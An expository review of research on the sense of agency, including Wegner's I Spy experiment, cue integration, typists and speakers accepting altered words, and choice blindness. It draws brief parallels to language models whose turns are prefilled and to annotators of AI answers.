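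Wegner and Wheatley tested priority in an experiment called *I Spy*, after the children's book that supplied its picture. Each of 51 students sat opposite the experimenters' accomplice, who posed as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. They stopped about every 30 seconds and rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

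The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On most trials, the accomplice let the student choose where to stop. On four trials, the accomplice followed recorded instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a plastic swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) reports that students gave forced stops an average rating of 44 when they had heard the word 30 seconds earlier and 60 when they had heard it 5 seconds earlier. They gave their own free stops an average of 56. A well-timed word could therefore make a stop forced by another person feel at least as intended as a free one.

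Hearing the word probably did not lead students to help the cursor towards the object it named, such as the swan. Wegner and Wheatley checked this on the free trials. Students stopped an average of 7.60 cm from an object when they had just heard its name, and 7.83 cm from it when the word referred to something outside the picture. The difference was not significant.

The evidence is rather weak. The accomplice often failed to force the right stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings at each delay, and just eight students had usable ratings at all four delays. The effect of timing just reached statistical significance (p < 0.05). Students also said that they often searched the picture for the object they had heard named. If a student was looking for the swan when the cursor stopped there, her rating may reflect a satisfied goal as much as an inference from a thought.

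Related experiments support the same conclusion. Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2004) asked people to stop a square moving on a screen, which the computer could also have stopped. Participants claimed more authorship when the experimenters had primed them with the position where the square stopped. In the "helping hands" experiment, which Shepherd also describes, participants faced a mirror with their arms at their sides while another person's gloved hands moved where their own would normally be. Participants who heard an instruction such as "wave hello with your right hand" with each movement rated their control and conscious will at 3.00 on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. They had issued no motor command for these movements, so no efference copy could have raised their ratings.

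### How much can inference explain?

In *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, Nahmias (2005) points out that these effects are small. A rating of 3 out of 7 is below the middle of the scale, so participants in the mirror experiment did not really feel that they were controlling the hands. The students in I Spy did not clearly claim the forced stops as their own either. Their ratings rose from about 45 to about 60, in a task where even free stops scored only 56. These experiments support the claim that thoughts can strengthen a sense of agency, but not the stronger claim that a suitable thought is enough to create one.

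Nahmias also doubts that the three conditions are sufficient outside the laboratory. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman called Christina who lost the sense of where her body was and learned to guide her movements by sight. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, but she felt disembodied and lacked a normal sense of agency. The conditions do not seem necessary either, because a practised musician can play a fast passage without a separate thought for each note and still feel like the author of the performance.

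Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, add that inference is often too slow. The brain has to distinguish self-produced sensations from external ones constantly. If it did so only after the event, the world would seem to move whenever the eyes did. Crickets can also tell their own sounds from others, although they probably have no concepts for reasoning about causes. Inference therefore probably does not explain the simplest forms of self-recognition, including the weaker sensation of a self-produced touch.

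Wegner and Wheatley drew a more radical conclusion from their theory. They argued that unconscious processes cause both the thought and the action, and that people are mistaken to believe their conscious thoughts cause what they do. Shepherd objects that an experience can be open to manipulation without being generally wrong. Visual illusions are easy to produce, for instance, but people's eyesight is still mostly accurate.

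### Feelings, judgments and weighted cues

Synofzik and colleagues argue that prediction and inference each explain only part of the sense of agency. Building on a 2008 proposal, they distinguish the feeling of agency, which automatically registers that an action is one's own, from the judgment of agency, which draws on that feeling, background beliefs and the circumstances. Someone alone in a room who hears a glass break behind her may not feel that she knocked it over, but may still conclude that she must have.

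*Narrators and comparators* (2007) attributes the experience of agency to low-level comparators and gives a person's conception of herself a role in her judgments. This comes close to saying that the comparator explains the feeling of agency and inference explains the judgment. Synofzik and colleagues disagree because events after an action can also change how people perceive it. They cite a study by Wilke and colleagues in which a pleasant or unpleasant outcome affected people's perception of their own movement, which a simple comparison of predicted and actual feedback would not explain.

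Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, question whether even the feeling of moving one's own body requires a comparator. They argue that a motor signal alone could explain the feeling just as well and more simply, and would avoid the problem that prediction error is also zero when a person sits still. They also argue that standard experiments concern control over events outside the body, while the comparator model came from research on the sensations that accompany movement.

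Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain combines several cues and gives more weight to the reliable ones. This theory is called *cue integration*. Some of the cues are available before the action, such as a motor prediction or a prior thought, while others come afterwards, such as the sight of the result. A cue is reliable if it varies little from one occasion to the next. Researchers on perception usually express this by making each cue's weight proportional to one divided by its variance. For a motor prediction $p$ and an outcome $o$, the combined rating is:

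$$A = w_p A_p + w_o A_o, \qquad w_p = \frac{1/\sigma_p^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + 1/\sigma_o^2}, \qquad w_o = 1 - w_p$$

Here $A_p$ and $A_o$ are the ratings that each cue would produce alone, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_o$ are their standard deviations. Suppose a participant misses a target but sees it turn green. The motor prediction alone would give a rating of 20, and the green target alone would give 80. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 10 and the outcome cue one of 20, their variances are 100 and 400. The prediction then gets a weight of 0.8 and the outcome a weight of 0.2, so the rating is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32. Combining the cues makes the estimate more precise than either cue alone, with a standard deviation of about 9.

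Now suppose the participant cannot see the cursor and has little idea where it went, so the standard deviation of the prediction rises to 40. Its variance is then 1,600, which reverses the weights. The rating becomes 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68, although the movement and the colour are the same as before. This could be why the colour mattered so much to Schreiner and colleagues' participants, and why Metcalfe and Greene's participants, who could watch the cursor, relied more on their movements.

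Cue integration would also explain why patients with schizophrenia, whose motor predictions seem to be imprecise, might rely more on what they see. Synofzik and colleagues add that an outcome's emotional significance can act as a cue, and that this might explain why patients with delusions of control rarely disown trivial actions.

Neither a faulty comparator nor a faulty inference readily explains why patients disown only some of their actions. Carruthers (2014), in *What makes us conscious of our own agency?*, suggests that the brain can unconsciously represent an action as one's own, and that a patient notices that this representation is missing only when he expects to feel in control. This is plausible, since people pay little attention to most of their movements, but it doesn't explain why a patient would expect to feel in control of one action and not another.

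An experiment by Moore and colleagues supports the idea that weights change with the available evidence. They played a tone as a prime, then people made an active or passive movement, and a second tone followed. The prime affected the perceived interval between the movement and the second tone in both cases, but more so for passive movements, where there was no motor prediction to rely on. Synofzik and colleagues advise caution because the prime may simply have linked two similar sounds.

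Schreiner and colleagues share Carruthers's worry that cue integration is too flexible to test, since a supporter can always say that the brain gave prediction no weight. Measuring the reliability of each cue beforehand would address this. An experimenter could ask participants where the invisible cursor had landed, measure how much their estimates varied, and use that to predict how much each person would rely on the colour. Until someone makes such measurements, reliability is only a possible explanation for the contrast between Schreiner and colleagues' experiments and Metcalfe and Greene's.

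Charalampaki and colleagues looked for separate contributions of movement and outcome to the sense of control, while keeping success almost constant. Forty participants used a lever to throw a virtual ball that swung round a pole and hit a target. They made two throws at a time, and on one of them the computer altered either the displayed hand movement or the ball's path. Participants said which throw they had controlled more and how confident they were.

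Their confidence tracked the accuracy of their answers about equally well for both kinds of alteration. But participants who were good at judging their answers about the hand were not necessarily good at judging those about the ball. Electrical activity in the brain also differed between the two conditions. These results fit a theory with several cues better than one with a single comparator. The missing correlation is weak evidence, however, because Charalampaki and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference in averages rather than a correlation.

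### Prediction and reconstruction together

Moore and Haggard's *Awareness of action* (2008) provides more direct evidence that people use both kinds of information. Expecting a tone was enough to shift the perceived time of a keypress when tones were common, but when they were less likely, the shift occurred only if the tone sounded. Cue integration can explain both results. If a tone nearly always follows, the expectation is reliable and the brain can use it without waiting for the tone. If tones are less predictable, the tone itself carries more information. But the expectation need not come from an efference copy, because participants could have learned how often the tone occurred. The experiment therefore supports a role for prediction in general more than it supports the comparator model.

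*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), the largest summary of this research, combines a meta-analysis of 75 studies of binding with another of 48 brain-imaging studies. It reports the two halves of intentional binding separately. The perceived time of the action shifted modestly, and more so when the action was more voluntary. The perceived time of the outcome shifted greatly. This second shift depended on how voluntary the action was, but it also varied with the delay, whether the outcome was good or bad, and which sense perceived it.

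Both halves of the effect seem to depend partly on the motor system, but the perceived time of the outcome also reflects information largely unrelated to the movement. The imaging studies fit this division. Voluntary action involved the cerebellum and areas of the cortex that prepare movement. Good and bad outcomes involved the caudate and putamen, deep in the brain, while delay involved the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. However, none of these studies measured binding, so the evidence linking each brain network to one half of the effect is indirect.

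## Typists and speakers who accept altered words as their own

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged movements, tones or coloured targets. A prefill changes the words attributed to a language model, so its closest human equivalents are experiments in which a computer secretly changes what people type or hear themselves say.

### Typing errors that a computer hid or invented

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump ran the best-known typing experiments, which Yong (2010) describes in *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*. In the first, 22 skilled typists copied 600 words that appeared one at a time on a screen, with their typing shown below each word. The computer sometimes corrected a typist's error on the screen and sometimes inserted an error the typist had not made.

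Typists tend to slow down after a mistake, a sign that they have registered it at some level. Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after real errors, including those the computer had corrected, but not after errors it had inserted. Their speed therefore depended on the keys they had pressed rather than on what they saw.

In interviews afterwards, most typists judged their typing by what appeared on the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and accepting the inserted errors as their own. Even when Logan and Crump asked directly whether the computer might sometimes have corrected their errors, about 20% said they had noticed nothing unusual.

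Typists might have noticed some changes and forgotten them by the interview, so Logan and Crump asked another 24 typists after every word whether they had typed it correctly. These typists took the blame for about 70% of the inserted errors and the credit for more than 80% of the corrected ones. They still slowed down only after real errors, even on trials where they gave the wrong answer.

In this second experiment, though, Logan and Crump asked only about accuracy, so typists could not report that the computer had interfered. Someone who sees a misspelled word on the screen may answer "no" simply because the word is wrong. In a third experiment, Logan and Crump explained what the computer would do and asked typists to distinguish their own errors and correct words from the computer's inserted errors and corrections. The typists recognised the inserted errors fairly well, but they noticed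 only about half of the corrections and took credit for the rest.

The warning gave typists no information about which keys they had pressed. If it made them more accurate, they must have had some evidence that they ignored while they trusted the screen. But they may also have become readier to blame the computer for any error, and so identified the inserted errors without knowing any better what they had typed. This is a weaker explanation for how they noticed corrections, because a correct word on the screen gives a typist no particular reason for suspicion. Noticing half of the corrections could reflect real knowledge if typists seldom raised false alarms about words they had typed correctly.

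### The two-loop account

Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two separate ways of detecting errors. The *outer loop* chooses the word and compares what appears on the screen with what the typist meant to write. The *inner loop* turns the word into keystrokes and monitors them through feedback from the fingers.

Suppose a typist means to write "house" but types "hoise", and the computer displays "house". The inner loop detects the wrong keystroke and slows the fingers. The outer loop detects no error because the intended word is on the screen, so the typist reports having typed it correctly. If she types "house" and the computer displays "hoise", the inner loop detects no error, but the outer loop does, and she takes the error to be her own.

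On this account, neither loop detects that someone else changed the text. One detects finger errors, and the other detects errors on the screen. A typist could compare the two and work out that the computer had changed the text, but typists seem to do this rarely unless given a reason.

Typists' own reports fit this explanation. In *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, they reported using the screen more often than any other source of information to detect errors. The same study cites further work by Snyder and colleagues, who also found that typists slowed down after real errors but not after inserted ones.

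Schreiner and colleagues cite the typing results as evidence for goal matching and against the comparator model. The findings on corrected errors do support their argument, and more convincingly than their own experiments, which did not show that participants had registered their misses. Logan and Crump's typists slowed down, so they had registered their errors at some level, but they still took credit for the correct word.

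Neither theory easily explains why typists usually accepted the inserted errors, since a misspelling matched neither their goal nor any prediction based on their keystrokes. They may have accepted the errors because nobody else appeared to be typing. Wegner and Wheatley's condition of exclusivity would then favour the typist as the author. Typists could also accept blame for an error without feeling in control of it.

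### Corrections that typists do not report

People can also fail to report their own typing errors when nobody has altered the text. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, analysed nearly 15,000 typing errors by 145 people. Participants heard a word of seven or eight letters, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then said whether they had made an error. The instructions stressed that corrected errors still counted.

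In the first of two studies, participants pressed backspace on 900 of the trials with errors, but on 173 of these (19.2%) they reported no error. Some might have pressed the wrong key when answering, so participants in the second study had to type out their answer. The rate fell to 10.3%, or 394 of 3,817 trials. Pinet and Nozari then asked specifically whether the participant had tried to correct anything. On 241 of the 394 trials, participants still said no.

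Pinet and Nozari argue that participants had not simply forgotten their corrections, because unreported corrections were, if anything, more common at the first and last letters of words, and people remember the beginning and end of a sequence best. However, on 825 trials without a backspace, participants made the opposite mistake and said they had attempted a correction. Some of the unreported corrections are therefore probably careless answers.

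Pinet and Nozari cite research on brain activity that supports the same conclusion. The error-related negativity, an electrical response that follows mistakes, occurs even when people do not report the mistake, although awareness of it may affect the size of the response.

### Saying one word and hearing another

Typists can look away from the screen, but speakers normally can't avoid hearing themselves. In *Speakers’ acceptance of Real‐Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) took advantage of this by having people say one word while hearing themselves say another.

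Seventy-eight Swedish speakers took a Stroop test, in which they saw colour words printed in coloured letters and had to name the colour of the letters. They wore sound-insulating headsets that played back their own voices. During the test, an experimenter secretly recorded them saying "grey" and "green", which sound similar in Swedish (*grå* and *grön*). Later, when the word "green" appeared in grey letters and a participant correctly said "grey", the headset blocked that word and played the recording of "green".

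The swap happened on four of the 250 trials. After each swap, and after four unaltered trials, the screen showed the question "What did you say?" On the unaltered trials, participants repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time. At the end, the experimenters interviewed participants with increasingly direct questions and counted even a vague suspicion as a detection.

Participants detected swaps much more often when the recorded word was mistimed. Lind and colleagues had decided beforehand that it should start 5 to 20 milliseconds after the spoken one, because longer delays might give the swap away. Participants detected 32% of the 92 swaps within this window, and they were certain that they had heard false feedback on only 4%. They detected 55.5% of the 63 swaps outside it, and were certain on 24%, according to the companion paper by Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), *Auditory feedback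 of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*.

Participants missed 91 swaps in all. The table shows how they responded to them, using the example of someone who says "grey" and hears "green".

| Response | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported having said "green" | 35 | 38.5% |
| Corrected themselves, for example with "I mean grey" | 15 | 16.5% |
| Answered "grey", but later told the interviewer that this was a correction | 27 | 29.7% |
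| Answered "grey", with no clear sign of what they believed they had said | 14 | 15.4% |

Lind and colleagues count the first three responses as acceptance, which gives a rate of 85% when detected swaps are excluded. Their supplementary data show that participants accepted 57 of all 92 well-timed swaps, or 62%, which is a better measure of how often the illusion worked.

### Do speakers find out what they mean by listening?

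In standard theories of speech production, a speaker first forms a definite message, then turns it into words and sounds, and monitors the result for errors. If so, speakers should easily notice when a whole word is wrong. Lind and colleagues propose instead that people often start speaking with only a rough idea of what they will say, and listen to themselves partly to find out what they have said. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that several candidate phrasings compete until one is spoken.

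The experiment is weak evidence for this larger claim. Participants knew they had to name the colour of the letters, and many of them corrected their supposed mistake. This suggests that they had a definite intention and relied on what they heard to judge whether they had carried it out. However, they could have worked out the right answer from their memory of the screen, so the corrections do not prove that they remembered an intention to say a particular word.

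The results fit cue integration well, and Lind and colleagues describe their position as similar. Speakers have several cues to what they said, including mouth movements and the sound that reaches the ear through the skull. In this experiment, the voice in the headphones often outweighed both. A study by Larson and colleagues, which the companion paper cites, also suggests that these cues compete. When the experimenters shifted the pitch that speakers heard, they adjusted their own pitch more if an anaesthetic had numbed their vocal folds.

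A cue also has to be plausible. The Stroop test offers two possible answers, the colour of the letters and the word they spell, and the swap always inserted the word they spell. Participants rarely made this mistake (their error rate was about 2%), but they could imagine making it. Lind and colleagues would not expect someone who names a picture of a cat to accept having said "mat".

### How many speakers noticed?

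In a published commentary, Meekings and colleagues objected that participants had detected about 73% of the swaps. Lind and colleagues had analysed only 155 of the 284 successful swaps, leaving out the 129 that came after a participant's first detection. The 73% figure matches a count of all 284 swaps that treats each as detected unless the participant clearly accepted the inserted word. Meekings and colleagues argued that if most participants knew what they had really said, hearing could hardly be the main way people monitor the meaning of their speech.

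Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) replied in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that people who have caught one swap start looking for others. Trials after that measure how well people can monitor their speech when they try, not how closely they monitor it in everyday life. This is a good reason to exclude those trials, but doing so could distort the result, because people who kept missing swaps contributed up to four trials each, while those who caught the first contributed only one.

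Looking only at the first swap avoids both problems. Participants detected 38% of first swaps, compared with 41% of all the swaps that Lind and colleagues analysed. Half of the first swaps were badly timed, so the exclusion seems to have made little difference to the detection rate. Most people missed a swap they had no reason to expect, but a large minority noticed it, so hearing was clearly not their only source of information about what they had said.

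Meekings and colleagues also questioned whether the participants had treated the recording as their own voice. A recording lacks the sound that speakers normally hear through their own skulls, and any voice saying the wrong word might have confused people just as much, so they wanted a control condition with a stranger's voice. Lind and colleagues replied that a perfect imitation was unnecessary. They were willing to conclude that speakers would use even another person's voice as evidence of what they had said, if the words were plausible enough.

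An earlier experiment partly supports this reply. In *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011) had women say "day" or "too" while a stranger's voice said the same word in their headphones. The women tended to agree that the voice they heard felt like a modified version of their own, but not that it felt like their own voice. Similarity between the voices doesn't explain this, because ten participants in a pilot study distinguished recordings of themselves from the stranger's every time.

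The stranger then said "page" or "test" on five consecutive trials, and the illusion collapsed. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, a wrong word usually did not have this effect, perhaps because participants heard it in their own voice and it was a plausible answer. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the voice or the plausibility mattered more. *I Hear My Voice; Therefore I Spoke* suggests that the voice matters. In an experiment with 29 adults, intentional binding was stronger when people heard their undistorted voice than when the experimenters had changed its pitch.

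The last objection was that the Stroop test is so demanding that it leaves people little capacity to monitor their speech. Lind and colleagues argued that it makes monitoring unusually easy, since people are on the alert for mistakes and each trial has one right answer, which they have just seen on the screen. Both arguments are plausible, and only experiments with ordinary conversation could settle this. Such experiments are difficult because the experimenter has to know in advance which word the speaker will say.

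### Registering and reporting

In the typing experiments, Logan and Crump measured both what typists registered and what they reported on the same trials, and found that the two disagreed. Lind and colleagues suggest that the speech systems of participants in their Stroop experiment detected the wrong word and that the participants overlooked this signal, but they did not measure the signal. They infer it from other studies, in which the brain's auditory areas respond less to a speaker's normal voice than to a distorted version of it. This reduction is smaller for rapid and complex speech, so the brain's prediction of a whole word may be too vague for it to detect a swap.

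Zheng and colleagues found a similar separation in speech. While hearing the stranger say "day", 39 of 62 women shifted their pitch towards the stranger's and only nine shifted away from it. After the wrong words broke the illusion, the shift was at least as large as before. The women's pitch continued to respond to the voice even though they no longer felt that it was a version of their own.

A false claim of authorship is therefore poor evidence that a person registered nothing unusual. A typist's fingers may have slowed at an error she denies making. But the slowing does not show that she knows who produced the word on the screen, since it would have happened whether or not the computer had changed anything. The same caution applies to a language model that moves away from a position inserted in its turn but still says it wrote the text.

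## Choice blindness: giving reasons for a choice one did not make

People can be wrong about what they chose, just as a typist who accepts an error that the computer inserted is wrong about which keys she pressed. In experiments on *choice blindness*, a person picks one of two options, the experimenter secretly gives her the other, and she fails to notice. She often then explains why she picked the option she was given. Her explanation is a *confabulation* if it is sincere but does not describe the real cause of her choice.

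In choice blindness, people can accept an outcome they did not choose. Their sense of agency has not failed, because they are right that they made a choice and wrong only about what they chose. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, produced almost the opposite mistake. Their participants rejected an outcome they wanted, with high confidence, because they had reached it through an incorrect action.

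Someone who notices the swap and politely keeps quiet is not choice-blind either. The same is true of someone who has forgotten her choice, although a faint memory would make a swap easier to miss. An observer may see the same behaviour in these two cases as in choice blindness, and most of the dispute about choice blindness is over how to tell the three apart.

### Faces on cards

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the term "choice blindness" in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards and the participant pointed to one. The experimenter then laid both cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

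On three of the 15 trials, a second card showing the other face was hidden behind each visible card. The experimenter slid the hidden card across to the participant and covered the original with his sleeve. She saw no picture for about two seconds and was then holding the card with the face she had rejected.

Each participant had either two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. The experimenters used two sets of faces, which independent raters gave average similarity scores of 5.7 and 3.4 out of 10. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They noticed more with unlimited time, but no more than 27% even when the faces were also dissimilar. Detection rates did not differ significantly between two and five seconds, or between the two sets of faces.

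In interviews afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly direct questions and finally explained the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something could look through their pictures and pick out the swapped ones. Even with these later detections, the total detection rate was no more than 26%. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters had asked participants who had shown no suspicion whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who never detected one, 84% said they would.

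Participants missed swaps even though they had looked at the pictures. In an earlier computer version, Johansson and colleagues tracked the eyes of 18 people, who looked at the pictures both before and after choosing but detected only 37% of the swaps.

The experimenters compared the reasons participants gave for swapped choices with those they gave for real ones. Raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The two sets of reasons were also similar in length, amount of laughter and how often participants could give no reason. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of their explanations.

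Some explanations were plainly false, as when a participant who had chosen a blonde woman said she liked the woman's dark hair. Others could only be about the original choice. For example, one participant praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn. She must have retained something about the face she had picked, so complete forgetting cannot explain her answer.

These results are hard to explain with either goal matching or the comparator model. The participant predicted and wanted one face, received another, and accepted it as her choice. Johansson and colleagues suggest that everyday intentions may be less detailed than such theories assume. If a participant's goal was only to pick an attractive face, the other face might have been close enough.

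### Jam, moral opinions and votes

The same research group took the experiment to a supermarket. *Magic on the Menu* describes how shoppers sampled two jams or two teas and said which they preferred. They then tried what was presented as their favourite again and explained their choice. Each jam jar had a different jam at each end, and the experimenters had turned the jars over between tastings. Shoppers who missed the swap were no less confident in their choice than usual.

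Most people care little about which of two jams they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried to reverse people's moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

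Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new set of statements underneath. Two of these reversed the originals, but the participant's ratings were unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters asked participants to read out three of their answers, including the two altered ones, and explain them.

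Participants immediately corrected about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed issues. They detected more later, which raised the totals to 44% and 50%. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who noticed a reversal usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal.

The experimenters then gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who did not know the original answers. The positions the raters inferred correlated strongly with the reversed answers (r = 0.71), and 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original opinion at least once. These explanations are better evidence than a remark about a face, because a participant who defends the monitoring of email must have registered the meaning of the altered statement.

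Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line between the two coalitions, then gave their views on 12 issues that divided the coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that placed them in the opposing coalition.

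Participants whose answers were altered shifted their voting intentions an average of 15.9 mm towards the altered total, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true total among 47 people whose answers were left alone. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% were open to changing sides, at a time when polls showed about 10% of voters undecided. But the 48% includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment and 6% who began undecided and then picked a side. Only 10% switched coalitions, while another 19% went from supporting one to being undecided.

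An Argentinian study found similar blindness to altered answers but no such political shift. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), magicians surveyed 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election. Participants detected 40% of the alterations they had to explain, but none of those who supported a candidate changed their voting intention. In an online version, about 3,100 participants left 55% of the altered answers uncorrected. Voting intentions changed for 5% of those with altered answers and 3.9% of those without, a non-significant difference.

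The different results in Sweden and Argentina suggest that people can defend an altered opinion on one issue without changing their party loyalty. Several Argentinian participants said strong feelings kept them from voting for the other party. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback on a survey made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but claims only that the effect held during the experiment.

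### Annotators who defended the wrong AI answer

Companies that train language models often pay people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, then train the models on these preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether such annotators would notice a swapped choice, and ran separate tests on language models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After 10 of the 20 choices, a new page presented one answer as the participant's choice, with a question about why they had chosen it. On four of these 10 pages, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected.

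Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate, and cited its claim about how bright the planet was.

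Wu used language models to sort the explanations by which answer they referred to, then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave a reason too vague to fit either in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

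Only 21% of the swaps therefore led to a clear defence of the rejected answer. The larger group, whose reasons fitted the original answer, must have remembered something about it. Wu interprets this as implicit detection of the swap. A more mundane explanation is that these participants already knew what they wanted to write and barely read the new page. They would then have missed the swap while still knowing why they had made their choice.

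### From choice blindness to weak self-knowledge

Researchers doubted people's explanations of their own choices long before these experiments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Wu describes their best-known example, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They cited nonexistent differences between the stockings.

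The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals were mistaken about their reasons, because some would have picked the pair on the right anyway. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue this research. With a swap, the experimenter knows what each person chose and can sometimes show that a particular explanation is false.

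One can set out the argument from choice blindness to weak self-knowledge in five steps:

1. After a swap, people sincerely give reasons for choosing an option they rejected.
2. These reasons cannot describe what caused the choice, because they are about something the person did not choose.
3. People give reasons for swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as reasons for real ones.
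4. If people could directly observe why they had chosen something, their reasons for real choices would differ from reasons they had made up.
5. People therefore probably make up reasons for their real choices too, by thinking of something plausible.

Johansson and colleagues raise this conclusion as a "radical reading" of their results but don't commit to it. Step 2 is true only of reasons specific to the swapped option. Someone who says she chose a woman for her nice face might be correctly describing why she made her original choice. In Wu's experiment, such vague reasons were more common than clear confabulations.

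The evidence for step 3 is weaker than it sounds. The explanations in the face experiment averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about as long as "she looks kind and has a nice smile". Raters could hardly find much difference in detail between remarks this short.

Step 4 is the weakest. A person might know exactly why she made a real choice and still invent an equally fluent reason when the picture in her hand contradicts her memory. The two explanations can sound alike even if she arrived at them in different ways.

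These objections do not rule out a more modest conclusion, that people sometimes give sincere, confident and detailed reasons that are false, and that neither they nor their listeners can tell from the explanation alone that the reasons are false. Some clear cases, such as the dark hair or the reversed moral opinions, are enough to support this. But it still depends on step 1, because a participant who knew about the swap and played along would not have been sincere.

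### Do people care enough to notice?

Perhaps people miss swaps because they hardly prefer one option to the other. Wu's annotators agreed with the preferences previously recorded for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of their choices may have reflected weak preferences. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones, which shows how much detection depends on the pictures.

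*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments in which people noticed the changes much more often. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. Adults detected almost all changes to their answers about whether they had broken rules, for example by cheating in an exam. In the paper's own experiments, participants were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice.

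Other results show that people can miss a change even when they care about the choice. In the moral survey, participants failed to detect 31.4% of the reversals of their most extreme answers, even though these reversals moved the answers from one end of the scale to the other. Swedish voters who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more answers than other voters. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also found that a choice's relevance to the person making it did not affect choice blindness.

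Strong preferences make choice blindness less common but don't eliminate it. When preferences are weak, choice blindness reveals less about self-knowledge. Someone who picks one of two similar faces almost at random may have had no definite reason for her choice. Her explanation would still be false, but it would not show that she had lost access to her real reason.

### What counts as noticing?

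Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers define detection. Johansson and colleagues relied on what participants said spontaneously, and acknowledged that they would probably have found more detections by asking after every trial whether the picture was the right one. They wanted to know what people notice when they have no reason for suspicion. They had "no doubt" that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them.

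Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the answer was not the one they had chosen. Grassi and colleagues also counted explanations that clearly referred to the original choice. Their rule could add the 69 explanations that fitted the original answer to Wu's 18 explicit objections, raising the detection rate from 9% to as much as 43.5%. Neither rule is obviously right. An explanation that fits the original choice shows that the person remembers that choice, but not that they noticed the swap.

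Detection also depends on how researchers question participants. In an experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues, participants detected 33% of swaps under the ordinary procedure and 80% when an interviewer helped them describe how they had made their choice. Like the typists who found more of the computer's corrections after a warning, these participants evidently had information that they did not normally use. This is evidence against the view that people are generally unable to know their own reasons.

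### Politeness and trust

Participants may also notice a swap but hesitate to accuse the experimenter of a trick or mistake. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said the interviews had ruled this out for the face experiment. Many participants were surprised to learn about the swaps, and some could hardly believe it. A polite person might feign surprise, but politeness explains less naturally why the 84% insisted, before being told about the swaps, that they would have noticed.

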